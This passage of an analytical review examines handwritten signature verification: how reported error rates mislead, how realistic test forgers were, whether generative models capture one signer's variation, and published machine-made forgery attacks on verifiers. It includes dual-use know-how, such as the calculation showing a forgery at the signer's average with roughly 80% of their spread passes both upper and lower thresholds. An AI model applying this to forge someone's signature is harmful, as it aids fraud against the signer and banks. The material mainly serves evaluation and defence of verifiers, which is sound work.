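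This suggests that a verifier that represents the signer's natural variation realistically is less vulnerable to a better-informed forger. The same change helped offline verifiers much less. The EER of a combination of two of them fell by 19% to 24%, mainly because it had more references.

Many image collections don't capture how a person's signature varies from day to day. *SigNet* (2017) reports that signers in the CEDAR collection wrote their 24 signatures 20 minutes apart, and signers in GPDS300 wrote theirs in a single day. An equal error rate (EER) measured on these collections probably underestimates the errors a bank would make when comparing a cheque with a signature from years ago.

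### Why error rates below 1% don't mean what they seem to

Some recent papers report EERs far below those in the competition. Li and Yang, for example, report 0.56% on MCYT-100, about a sixth of the winner's 3.33%. Most of this difference comes from the design of the tests.

The largest factor is the threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lower score means a better match.

| | Genuine scores | Forgery scores |
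|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |

The verifier makes no errors with a threshold of 3.5 for Anna and 5.5 for Ben. On the same signatures, with a single threshold of 4.5 for both, it rejects one genuine signature in six and accepts one forgery in six, an equal error rate (EER) of 16.7%. A bank can't set thresholds for each customer this way because it has no forgeries of their signatures.

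When Li and Yang gave the competition winner's method a separate threshold for each writer, its EER on the real signatures in DeepSignDB fell from 2.54% to 1.00% for a stylus and from 6.99% to 3.46% for a finger. The 2004 competition also averaged EERs calculated separately for each signer, so its 2.84% should be compared with these lower figures. A result with separate thresholds is still a useful estimate of what a verifier could do if someone found a way to set each customer's threshold correctly.

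The test on MCYT-100 was also easier in other ways. It used five reference signatures where the competition allowed one, and nobody had removed the bad forgeries. The test was small too, with 100 writers, 2,000 genuine signatures and 2,500 forgeries to check, so an EER of 0.56% means about 11 wrong rejections and 14 wrong acceptances. Li and Yang tried six versions of one setting. The best gave 0.56%, and the other five gave between 0.63% and 0.68%.

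Separate thresholds are even riskier when there are few signatures per writer. *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2026) reports EERs with both kinds of threshold, which makes comparison easier. But its test on one collection used only five genuine signatures and five skilled forgeries per writer, and with so few, a threshold can easily separate them by chance.

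### What an error rate means when forgeries are rare

The competition's signatures included many forgeries, but most signatures a bank receives are presumably genuine. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 signatures, of which 1% are forged, using a verifier with an EER of 3.33%. The verifier catches about 97 of the 100 forgeries but also rejects about 330 of the 9,900 genuine signatures, so only about 23% of the signatures it rejects are forgeries.

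In general, if $\pi$ is the share of signatures that are forged, the share of rejected signatures that are forged is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FAR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FRR}}$$

where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The competition winner's results give the following numbers.

| Setting | Forgeries caught, of 100 | Genuine signatures rejected, of 9,900 | Rejections that are forgeries |
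|---|---|---|---|
| Stylus, at the EER | 97 | 330 | 23% |
| Finger, at the EER | 93 | 734 | 11% |
| Stylus, accepting 0.1% of forgeries | 100 | About 1,980 | 5% |
| Finger, accepting 0.1% of forgeries | 100 | More than 3,960 | Under 2.5% |

With a stylus, a stricter threshold catches three more forgeries but rejects about 1,650 more customers. If only one signature in a thousand is forged, the share of rejections that are correct falls to about 3% at the stylus equal error rate.

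A bank could have an examiner check the rejected signatures. At the error rates that Moshe Kam and colleagues measured, the examiner would wrongly reject about 7% of the genuine signatures, or about 23 of the 330, and correctly reject nearly all the 97 forgeries. About 80% of the final rejections would then be correct. This estimate is optimistic, because the genuine signatures that a verifier wrongly rejects are likely to be unusual ones that an examiner would also misjudge.

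### Who were the forgers?

All these error rates depend on how good the forgers were, and most of the forgers were volunteers who copied a stranger's signature for a few minutes.

| Test | Forgers | What they saw | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 competition | At least 4 other signers per target | A replay of the movement | "A few times" |
| Tablet PC test (2005) | 3 other signers per target | An animation, with pressure shown as line thickness | Until satisfied |
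| BiosecurID | 3 people per target | From one look at the image to unlimited replays | None, or one minute on paper |
| 2021 competition | 4 people per target | The image, then the movement | Some practised first, others copied with a guide |

People who practise "until satisfied" stop when the copy looks right to them and may not notice errors in timing. In the 2005 test, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues reminded forgers to imitate the rhythm as well as the shape, but each forger moved on to another target after five attempts. In BiosecurID, the same three people forged each target in all four sessions, so they gained experience with that signature as they received more information. Some of the effect attributed to skill there may come from repetition.

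The 2021 competition partly corrects for unskilled volunteers by choosing only the best forgeries, but the best of 16 attempts by four amateurs may still be much worse than a professional's work. Ballard and colleagues are among the few who trained their forgers first. Yeung and colleagues warned in 2004 that a system's performance could vary significantly with how the forgeries were made, and that their competition was not a certification.

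The benchmarks also score each questioned signature separately, so they cannot show whether people can imitate how a signer's signatures vary. The 2021 competition included no replays, disguised signatures or machine-made forgeries.

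## Can a generative model learn one person's variation?

Human forgers mostly fail to match the signer's average size and speed, making copies that are too large or too slow. A program that starts from a recording of a genuine signature already has the right size and timing, and it can produce as many new versions as its user wants. These versions must differ from each other, so the program needs a source of variation.

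A program could learn the signer's average form, which is the usual shape of the signature and movement of the pen. It could learn general variation, which is how most people's signatures vary. Or it could learn personal variation, which is how this signer's variation differs from most people's. In the invented example of the woman who signs in 2.0 seconds, that time is part of her average form. If most customers' signing times had a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, that would be general variation, and her own standard deviation of 0.1 seconds would be personal variation. A habit of shortening the last stroke whenever she hurries would also be personal variation.

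Showing that a model has learned a person's average signature, how signatures vary in general, or how that person's signature varies takes different evidence in each case. If a classifier attributes a generated signature to the right person, the model has probably captured the average form. Comparing large sets of generated and real signatures in many people's names tests general variation. Testing personal variation requires comparing the spread of many real and many generated signatures in one person's name. Researchers have published plenty of evidence on average form but very little on personal variation.

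### Synthetic signatures as training data

Most people who generate signatures want data for building and testing verifiers. In *Synthetic on-line signature generation. Part I*, Galbally, Plamondon and colleagues (2012) explain that collecting signatures is slow and expensive, and that privacy law makes them hard to share. They also distinguish programs that duplicate a real person's signature from programs that invent a signer.

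Their own program generates signatures for invented signers. In real signatures, nearly all the energy of the pen's path is in its slow components, so the program makes a path from random noise by keeping mainly the slow part. It then adds pressure and refits the movement with sigma-lognormal strokes to get a "master" signature. Finally, it makes duplicates of the master by slightly changing the stroke parameters or distorting the recording. In the companion paper, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2012) compared real and synthetic collections by appearance, by their statistics and by how well three verifiers performed on them. These comparisons can test average forms and general variation, but they can't test whether the program reproduces one person's variation, because an invented signer has no real signatures to compare with the duplicates.

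*Quasi-Synthetic Riemannian Data Generation for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2025) does something similar without drawing any signatures. It fits a statistical model to measurements of real signatures and treats each cluster centre as an invented writer. It then generates that writer's genuine signatures and forgeries as random points around the same centre, with different spreads. This is convenient for training, but it differs from human forgery because people's imitations usually centre on a different point from the genuine signatures.

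A generative model can also help a verifier without producing any signatures for it. In *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distort a patch of a signature until it is unrecognisable and train a network to rebuild it using an intact patch from elsewhere in the same signature. A verifier then reuses the part of the network that reads the intact patch. That part learns which traits stay the same across one signature, but this is not the same as learning how one signature differs from the next.

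### Changing the strokes

The sigma-lognormal model can be used to make new versions of a real signature by extracting its stroke parameters, changing them a little and rebuilding the movement. In *SynSig2Vec*, Lai, Jin and colleagues (2020) treated slightly changed versions as extra genuine signatures and more strongly changed ones as stand-ins for skilled forgeries.

| Stroke parameter | Change for a "genuine" version | Change for a "forgery" |
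|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 2.5% | 4–6.5% |
| Start time | Up to 2.1% | 3.3–5.5% |
| Delay | Up to 6.7% | 10–17% |
| Spread of the response | Up to 8.1% | 12–21% |

Lai and colleagues also turned the strokes by small random angles. None of these ranges comes from the signer, so a very consistent signer gets the same ranges as a very variable one. Most derive from an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, which tested how far a synthetic letter can change before people no longer recognise it, not how much anyone's writing varies. Lai and colleagues set the range for stroke length by eye, then did a rough search for the fraction of each range to use.

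The changes are also linked in an unnatural way, because every stroke written without lifting the pen is changed by the same random percentage. Suppose a signature has 20 equal strokes in a row and each varies in length by 5%. If they all vary together, the total length varies by 5%. If they vary independently, it varies by only 1.1%, because most of the changes cancel out. A real signer is presumably somewhere in between, and how closely their strokes vary together is part of that person's variation.

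The synthetic signatures worked at least as well as real ones as training data. On the MCYT-100 collection, with five references, a verifier trained on synthetic versions of genuine signatures and synthetic forgeries had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.71%, against 1.99% for one trained on real genuine signatures and real forgeries. With one reference, the EERs were 5.50% and 6.21%. When only the genuine signatures were synthetic, the EER changed by at most 0.21 percentage points in all four tests, rising in two and falling in two. These perturbations therefore seem to be a fair substitute for general variation, at least for training a network to check other people's signatures. The tests did not measure whether a person's synthetic signatures vary the way their real ones do. Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage over real data to the synthetic signatures clustering tightly around the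 original.

### Fitting the variation to real writers

Maruyama and colleagues objected to choosing such ranges by hand. They worked with signature images and a duplicating program by Diaz and colleagues, which bends a signature along a sine wave. Six of its settings have the most effect on how much the duplicates vary. Diaz and colleagues had chosen values that made the duplicates look human and helped a verifier. Maruyama and colleagues instead searched for the best values for each of 20 real writers.

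Their criterion was that duplicates and real signatures should be thoroughly mixed. A neural network turned each image into 2,048 numbers. For each signature, they took the average distance *a* to the others in its own group (real or duplicate) and the average distance *b* to the other group, and calculated

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The silhouette index, an average over all signatures, is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The researchers then averaged the 20 writers' settings and tested the result on other people, using 12 real signatures and 12 duplicates per writer. A second method skipped the images and added random noise to the 2,048 numbers.

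| Collection | Hand-picked settings | Fitted settings | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPDS-300 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MCYT-75 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| CEDAR | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

*Average silhouette index, ignoring its sign (0 is best)*

This compares signatures within each writer, which most work on generated handwriting doesn't do, but the index is a weak test of spread. If the program had returned the 12 real signatures unchanged, each would be at distance zero from its own copy, so *b* would be 11/12 of *a* and the absolute value of the index would be 0.083. That is better than the hand-picked settings scored on every collection. Even an index of 0.04 doesn't show that the spread is right, because with this many measurements, duplicates that had the right centre but varied 35% too little would score about 0.04.

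The duplicates also inherit variation from their originals. Twelve duplicates of twelve different signatures will differ even if the program adds almost no variation of its own, and the fitted settings distort the originals much less than the hand-picked settings do. A forger with a single specimen would have no variation among originals to draw on.

The method averages its settings across writers, and Maruyama and colleagues say that the averaged settings do not represent each writer's variability. The poor result on CEDAR shows the effect. Its signers are more consistent than those in GPDS, where the settings came from, with squared distances from their own average that are 27% smaller. The search had found a different best range of noise for each of the 20 writers, so personal variation could be learned, but this required a set of real signatures from each writer.

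### Neural networks that write

A neural network can learn how signatures vary without a formula for the strokes. Tolosana, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2021), in *DeepWriteSYN*, trained one on pen recordings from 1,084 people and tested it on other people. The program cuts a signature into short segments based on changes in pen speed. One half of the network compresses each segment into a list of 128 numbers, with some randomness, and the other half redraws the segment point by point.

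Two manual settings control the amount of variation. With both at 0 the output almost copies the input, and with both near 1 it is sometimes badly distorted. The same values apply to the whole signature and to every signer, and Tolosana and colleagues judged by eye whether the results looked like natural variation. The program joins the redrawn segments end to end in their original order, so it has no good way to make a change in one segment depend on a change in another.

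They did measure how the synthetic signatures affect a verifier that has only one real reference. Its EER against skilled forgeries was 19.79%. Adding three synthetic references reduced it to 15.32%, while adding three real ones reduced it to 13.73%. With twelve synthetic references it fell to 9.36%. But the best results came with both settings at 0, when the program varied the signature least, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that the synthetic variation is realistic. Twelve near-copies of one signature can't contain more information about the signer's range than four real signatures. The extra references probably help in some other way, perhaps by averaging out the verifier's erratic responses to tiny changes.

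*AuthSig* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to deliberately separating average form from variation. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. Two inputs guide the model. A "content" code is meant to be the same for all of a person's signatures, and a "style" code is meant to differ each time. The system is designed to protect scanned signatures from reuse. Each generated signature carries a hidden message that ties it to one document, encoded in style changes too small for people to notice. The variation therefore has to escape notice, but it doesn't have to match the signer's own variation.

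Some of the variation this model learned was also artificial. To get enough training images, Zhang and colleagues shifted points along each signature by random distances, drawn from the same distribution for every signer. They trained on signatures of 120 people from GPDS, with 54 images per person. According to Maruyama and colleagues, GPDS has 24 genuine signatures and 30 skilled forgeries per person, 54 in total. Unless Zhang and colleagues excluded the forgeries, the model learned the forgers' variation along with the signers'.

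### Handwriting in someone's style

The best-known generators produce new words in a given person's handwriting. A typical one, DiffusionPen, is a diffusion model that takes the text to write and five sample words by the writer. It converts the samples into a style code, and its training makes codes for the same writer more alike and codes for different writers less alike. The code should therefore identify the writer well but preserve little of how that writer's words differ from each other. If so, the variation in the output comes mostly from the initial random noise and the choice of samples, and the model has learned how to use both from all its training writers together.

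Yazbeck, Peer and Fischer (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification*, tested how well this model preserves a writer's identity. They trained a classifier on real words by 310 people, then ran it on generated words. With pure black and white images, the classifier named the intended writer 78% of the time, compared with 83% for real words. With grey tones, it was right only 9% of the time, compared with 94% for real words, probably because it relied partly on ink and pen, which the generator does not reproduce. In a similar test, earlier generators called GANs scored under 5%, while a diffusion model scored about 70%.

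These figures measure average form, so a generator that wrote every word in the writer's most typical way would do very well on them. Yazbeck and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training classifiers on generated words and testing them on real ones. This is a better test of variation, because if the generated words cover too narrow a range, the classifier will not recognise a writer's less typical words.

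| Training words | Modern, black and white | Modern, grey | Historical, black and white | Historical, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.87% | 94.29% | 77.29% | 88.04% |
| Generated | 73.78% | 66.76% | 44.83% | 25.72% |
| Both | 83.98% | 94.09% | 78.62% | 85.80% |

*Share of real test words attributed to the right writer*

With black-and-white images, accuracy was about 9 points lower for generated words than for real ones in modern writing, and 32 points lower in historical letters. The letter writers' samples span a longer period, so each person's handwriting may vary more, and the larger gap could mean that the generator missed some of that variation. This is only suggestive, because historical letters are also harder to imitate for other reasons. For modern writing, doubling the number of generated words cut the gap to 4 points, so some of it came from having too few words, but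 adding still more lowered accuracy again.

The generator had also learned from real writing by the same people, about 257 words each for the modern writers. With one word from an unfamiliar writer, a similar generator does much worse. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InkShield*, a paper on protecting handwriting posted online from imitation. They gave One-DM, a diffusion model that needs only one sample, a single word by each of 161 people and had it write 80 new words per person. Two programs for recognising writers picked the right person for 13.2% and 10.7% of the generated words, compared with 79.8% and 65.2% of real words. Guessing would be right 0.6% of the time, so the model had learned something from one word, but not enough to get the average form right reliably.

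Newer models such as *DiffInk* (2025) generate the movement of the pen as well as an image. *BoundInk* (2026) also does this, and classifiers attribute its words to the intended writer much more often than words from earlier systems. This is again evidence about single outputs. These systems matter for forgery because they generate the pen movement that a human forger with only an image has to guess.

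The direct evidence suggests that generative models mostly learn one person's variation poorly. *Dual Orthogonal Guidance for Robust Diffusion-based Handwritten Text Generation* (2025) reports that diffusion models tend to memorise their training data and often struggle to vary the same word in one person's style, especially if they have seen that person write it only once. This applies to signatures, which repeat the same few letters every time. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model given few samples fails to capture the distribution of a writer's variation and produces characters of inconsistent quality. Its proposed remedy, training the model on people's preferences between outputs, made the characters more readable, but people may prefer handwriting that is tidier than the writer's own.

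*DohaScript* (2026) compares generated and real handwritten Hindi words. On a scale where 1 means identical, the generated words had an average similarity of 0.955 to each other, and the real words 0.929. When similarity is converted to distance, the spread of the generated words is about 20% narrower. But the comparison pools all the writers, so the generator may have produced too few different handwriting styles rather than too little variation within each. The generator was also a GAN, an older type of model.

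### What a few samples can show

Part of the difficulty is statistical and would affect any program. If a feature follows a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from *n* samples has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

A forger can't estimate how much a person's signing varies from one specimen. With 5 samples, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is 35% of the true value, and with 25 it is 14%. Getting it down to 5% takes about 200 samples. If a woman's signing times have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, a forger who has five of them would typically estimate it at somewhere between 0.065 and 0.135 seconds.

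How features vary together is even harder to learn. With 40 features, there are 40 variances and 780 covariances to estimate, 820 numbers in all. Five signatures can vary around their own average in at most four independent directions, so a program that reproduced only their variation would produce signatures that never change in the other 36.

A sensible program therefore combines the signer's own signatures with data about people in general. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's standard deviations for some feature typically differ from the population average by 30%. Using that average for everyone gives an error of 30%, compared with 35% from using five of the signer's signatures alone. Weighting the two in the best way reduces the error to 23%. With 25 signatures, the signer's own data give an error of 14%, and adding the population average reduces it only to 13%. So with the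 few specimens a forger is likely to have, a good model's estimate of someone's variation is based mostly on general variation.

The bank usually has only a few references too, so it doesn't know the right spread well enough to reject a forgery whose spread is slightly wrong.

### A forgery at the writer's average

For one forgery, the program may not need to know the signer's variation at all. Suppose a verifier measures 10 independent features and expresses each as *z*, the number of the signer's standard deviations from the signer's average. It then adds up the squares:

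$$d^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_{10}^2$$

Genuine signatures have an average $d^2$ of 10, and 95% of them are below 18.3, so a verifier that accepts everything below 18.3 rejects one genuine signature in 20. A forgery that is exactly average in every feature has a $d^2$ of 0, so the verifier always accepts it, with a better score than any signature the real signer is likely to write.

That score ought to look suspicious. A genuine signature falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average on any one feature about 8% of the time, but the chance of it doing so on all ten is about one in 100 billion. Genuine signatures are nearly always some distance from the average, because each differs from it in some feature. Only 1% have a $d^2$ below 2.56, so a verifier that also rejected anything under that limit would catch the perfectly average forgery and wrongly reject only one more genuine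 signature in 100.

A forger can get past the lower limit by adding some variation, which needn't be very accurate. The table shows forgeries that match the signer's average in every feature and have a given fraction of the signer's spread.

| Spread of the forgeries | Average $d^2$ | Below 18.3 | Below 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Half the signer's | 2.5 | Nearly 100% | 58% |
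| 80% of the signer's | 6.4 | 99.9% | 5% |
| The same as the signer's | 10 | 95% | 1% |

If the spread of the forgeries is 20% too narrow, the two limits together still accept about 95% of them, compared with 94% of genuine signatures. Imitating how handwriting varies in general will often be enough to achieve this.

Personal variation matters more if the signer is unusual and the verifier accounts for it. Suppose the program gives every feature the typical spread, but the signer varies half as much as other people in five features and one and a half times as much in the other five. The average $d^2$ of the forgeries is then $5 \times 4 + 5 \times 0.44 = 22.2$, which is above the upper limit. The five consistent features contribute 20 of that total.

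### What a perfect generator would leave

Statistics also sets a limit on what any detector can do. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of genuine signatures accepted and the share of forgeries rejected. If *p* is the distribution of the signer's signatures and *q* the distribution of the generator's, the best balanced accuracy that any detector can have on a single signature is

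$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,TV(p, q), \qquad TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a perfect generator it is 0, so the best detector does no better than a coin toss, whatever its design and however many genuine signatures it has been given. This limit applies only to what the recording contains, not to other evidence such as where the file came from. Nobody has shown that any existing generator comes close to perfect for a particular signer.

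For the generator whose spread is 20% too narrow, the best possible balanced accuracy is 55% with one feature and 69% with ten. A bank couldn't use a test that weak on one cheque. But the mismatch is the same in every signature the generator makes, so the evidence adds up. If *s* is the generator's spread as a fraction of the signer's, each feature of each forged signature provides on average

$$\ln\frac{1}{s} + \frac{s^2 - 1}{2}$$

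units of evidence, called nats. With *s* = 0.8 this is 0.043. Raising *e* to the total number of nats gives the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of forgery.

| Forged signatures, 10 features each | Evidence (nats) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 75 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 5,600 |

These are typical values, and a particular batch could provide more or less. Features that depend on each other also count for less than independent ones.

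With few specimens, a good generator could get its error down to about 20% at best, because in the invented example the best combination of the five signatures and the population average was off by 23%. For small errors, the evidence per feature is roughly the square of the relative error, so a generator that used only the five signatures, with a typical error of 35%, would be detected about three times as fast as one with an error of 20%.

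To use any of this, a bank has to know the signer's true spread. If it pools ten independent features, five references give the overall spread to within about 11%, so a generator that is 20% too narrow on every feature would be only just noticeable. With 25 references, the margin falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the references show the signer's full range. References from a single day miss some of that range, and a generator that learned from the same references would seem to have the right spread.

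## Have machine-made forgeries got past verifiers and examiners?

Researchers have been getting machine-made forgeries past verifiers for two decades. But most of the verifiers were weak, and almost no one checked whether the forgeries varied the way the target's own writing does. Researchers have only just begun to test such forgeries on examiners.

### Forging a passphrase from other writing

In *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti tested human and machine forgers against the same verifier. Over two months they collected 11,038 samples from 50 people on tablet computers. The participants wrote passphrases instead of signatures, partly for privacy and partly because a leaked signature is hard to change. Each person wrote five two-word phrases, such as "crisis management", ten times in one session and ten times again about two weeks later. They also wrote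 65 other phrases once each, from which the machine built its forgeries.

The verifier measured 36 features of a phrase, 15 of shape and 21 of timing. For each feature, it took the range from the lowest to the highest value in a person's own samples and widened it a little, so a writer who varied more got a wider range. If someone's samples took between 4.0 and 5.0 seconds and the verifier added a tenth of a second at each end, anything from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds would be within range. The verifier accepted a new sample if few enough of its features fell outside their ranges.

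| Forgery | What the forger had | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing (another person's normal writing of the phrase) | 5.5% |
| Static | An image of the phrase | 6.0% |
| Dynamic | A real-time replay | 7.9% |
| Trained human | A replay, some tuition and practice | 20.6% |
| Generative | Recordings of the target's other writing | 27.4% |

The trained forgers were nine people who had shown some talent in the earlier rounds, three each for cursive, block and mixed writing. The researchers explained what such systems measure and gave each forger 15 phrases in a style that suited them. The forgers could replay the original, compare their attempts with it and hand in the best one. They needed less than two hours. The 20.6% EER is rough because it comes from only nine people and 135 forgeries. The researchers had also picked more than half of the targets from the ten easiest people to forge,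 but correcting for that lowered the EER only to 20.0%.

People who shared the target's style of writing and wrote the phrase normally sometimes got past the verifier more often than untrained forgers trying to imitate the target's writing. Ballard and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural writing that comes from concentrating on a forgery, an example of the forger's dilemma.

The program cut short pieces, averaging 1.64 characters, from the target's recordings of other phrases and joined them to spell the passphrase. It based the spacing and timing between pieces on what was usual for other people with a similar style. Each forgery drew on about seven of the target's samples. The researchers counted every forgery the program made, up to 25 per phrase, whereas the trained humans submitted only their best, so the comparison favours the humans.

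These EERs understate the danger to a system already in use. The genuine samples were the same in every test, so each EER is also the share of them that the verifier rejected at that setting. It rejected about 27% when it allowed three wrong features, 21% when it allowed four and 8% when it allowed seven. Someone who had tested only against untrained forgers with a replay would have allowed seven. At that setting, training had raised the nine forgers' success by 47 percentage points for mixed writing, 34 for block and 18 for cursive, so the verifier accepted at least about a third of their forgeries. It must also have accepted more than 27% of the machine's forgeries, because allowing more wrong features lets more forgeries through.

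### When the forger has only paper

Recordings of a person's other tablet writing are hard to get, but an attacker may find their discarded handwritten notes. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose gave the attacker only images of the target's ordinary writing. Four people traced the images to recover the shapes and probable order of the strokes. A program then added pen speeds typical of other writers with a similar style, so none of the timing came from the target.

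The team tried two sets of features, the 24 that an earlier research group had proposed and their own 36.

| Forgery | EER, earlier 24 features | EER, selected 36 features |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Dynamic | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Trained human | 23.2% | 20.1% |
| Machine, from images | 18.6% | 17.2% |

Without any data on the target's timing, the machine did nearly as well as the trained humans and much better than untrained people who had watched a replay. The trained humans made 14 attempts at each phrase on average, and one wrote a single phrase 106 times before he was satisfied.

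Choosing better features helped mostly against the weaker forgers. It cut the EER for dynamic forgeries by more than a third, but for machine-made forgeries by only about 8%. This is partly because the team kept the features that genuine writers reproduced reliably and forgers with a replay got wrong, then measured the dynamic EER on forgeries by those same forgers. The 7.9% and 8.2% are therefore probably too low, and the jump from untrained to trained forgers looks a little bigger than it was.

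The attack worked much better on some writers than on others. Ballard and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable were those whose pen speed was close to average, which makes sense if the program had only average speeds to work with. This also fits the earlier calculation that a forger with few specimens has to rely mostly on how people write in general.

### Would it work on signatures, or on today's verifiers?

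Ballard and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their conclusions don't directly apply to stylised writing such as a true signature. A signature is often a flourish with few of the letters its owner uses elsewhere, so an attacker could not assemble one from the owner's notes and shopping lists. Signatures are also better practised than a phrase the writer has just seen for the first time, which should make them more consistent and leave a forger less room for error.

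Their verifier was also weak by current standards. Its EER against random forgeries was 5.5%, compared with 1.00% for plain dynamic time warping (DTW) with a stylus in the 2021 competition. The two tests used different writing, so the comparison is rough, but a fivefold gap is hard to explain by that alone. The verifier also used summaries such as total time and width, which leave out much of the moment-by-moment detail that DTW compares.

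But an attacker who has stolen a recording of the signature itself doesn't need to build anything. They could submit slightly altered versions of it, and some verifiers may learn to accept them, because training on slightly changed copies, as Lai and colleagues did, probably makes a network tolerant of a lightly edited recording.

No published attack seems to have tested machine-made pen recordings against a verifier from the last few years. The tests of *GAFSV-Net* and of Li and Yang's system, like the 2021 competition, used skilled and random forgeries, both made by people. Their low error rates therefore don't directly measure how well verifiers detect generated forgeries. This gap is more likely due to habit than difficulty, because researchers have had suitable generators since at least 2012, and the standard collections already include skilled forgeries.

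*Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-Independent Signature Verification* (Bird, 2022) describes two older attacks on signature verifiers that needed neither a forger nor the target's writing. In one, a group in Madrid broke into a system 95% of the time with a search that kept improving its guess. Ballard and colleagues had already dismissed such searches as unrealistic, because they work only if the system reveals how close each attempt came. In the other, researchers submitted synthetic signatures in bulk, and at most 0.04% succeeded. At that rate, one try on each of 1,000 accounts would have about a one in three chance of getting into at least one. Knowing only how handwriting varies among people in general is therefore almost useless against a particular person, but might still help a thief who would accept any account.

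### Robots and generated images

Bird's own experiment attacked an image verifier, a neural network that classified each signature image as genuine or forged without comparing it with reference signatures. He trained it on the CEDAR collection, which has 24 genuine signatures and 24 forgeries for each of 55 people, and it was right 87% of the time.

Bird had two inexpensive pen-holding robots each copy 25 genuine signatures onto paper, then scanned the copies. He also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce signature images that would pass as genuine. Afterwards he retrained the verifier with 25 more examples from each source, labelled as forgeries.

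| Forger | Accepted at first | Accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Line-us robot | 6 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| iDraw 2.0 robot | 8 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| GAN, small test | 10 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| GAN, large test | 297 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

The network rejected more than two thirds of the robots' copies, even though the robots were copying genuine signatures, most of which it would normally accept. The robots got the overall shape right, but according to Bird they lost some of the tiny squiggles and changed how lines crossed. Differences of this kind probably led the network to reject the copies. If so, small errors in the line mattered more to this verifier than having copied the right signature.

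We can learn very little about forgery from the GAN's success. Bird had it generate a "real" signature, not any particular person's, and he describes most of the output as "generalised clouds of pixels", with the occasional recognisable letter. A clerk would presumably have rejected these at once. The network accepted nearly 30% of them, which shows how badly a classifier can go wrong on images unlike any it was trained on.

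Judging by the large test, retraining clearly worked against the GAN, but the drop from six to three out of 25 for the Line-us robot could easily be luck. Bird gives no figure for how many genuine signatures the retrained network rejected. This matters because the robots' copies have nearly the same shape as real signatures, so a network that learns to reject the copies may start to reject real signatures too.

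The highest success rates come from Amjad, Goeller and colleagues (2024), in *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)*. They trained a GAN to translate between genuine and forged signature images, then tested its output on four image verifiers.

| Generator | Accepted by the four verifiers |
|---|---|
| Their GAN, best version | 91–100% |
| Their GAN, ordinary training | 89–98% |
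| An earlier GAN designed around strokes | 59–76% |
| A diffusion model | 18–29% |

*Results with the CEDAR collection*

The journal version, *Block induced signature generative adversarial network (BISGAN)* (2026), reports success rates of 88% to 100% against four image verifiers, but this is not enough to conclude that such verifiers no longer work. The attackers trained their generator on the same collections as the verifiers, which a real forger could not count on. Three of the verifiers were general-purpose image classifiers, and all four were trained on small collections, which Amjad and colleagues concede may have affected the results. The number of forgeries is also unclear. They say they generated ten from each model, but ten trials cannot produce a rate such as 96.25%, and most of their percentages would fit 80 trials.

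Their best version learned mainly from human forgeries instead of genuine signatures. The idea was that different forgers make different mistakes, which would cancel out and leave something close to the original. This is doubtful, because forgers share some mistakes, such as writing too large. The gain from this training was at most 2.5 percentage points, or about two signatures in 80, in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

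Two of the three collections that Amjad and colleagues used consist of pen recordings, including the signatures from the 2021 competition, which they first converted to images. The 97.5% success rate reported for the competition's signatures therefore does not show that anyone beat its verifiers, because those check pen movement, which the images do not preserve.

Generators that have to imitate a stranger's ordinary handwriting do much worse. Xiong and colleagues, whose one-word experiment was described earlier, also tried two other generators, and recognition programs matched only about 6% of their words to the right person out of 161. One of the two worked from five sample words instead of one, which evidently didn't help. However, a verifier's task is easier than picking one writer out of 161. The programs ranked the right person among their top five for 34% to 39% of the best generator's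 words, so a lenient verifier might accept a fair number of them.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a way to protect handwriting before its owner posts it online. They made faint changes along the edges of the ink to mislead the generator. This cut the best generator's matches from about 12% to 2%, but they had designed the changes using that generator. Against the other two, the changes removed only about a third of the matches above chance.

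### Signatures from general image models

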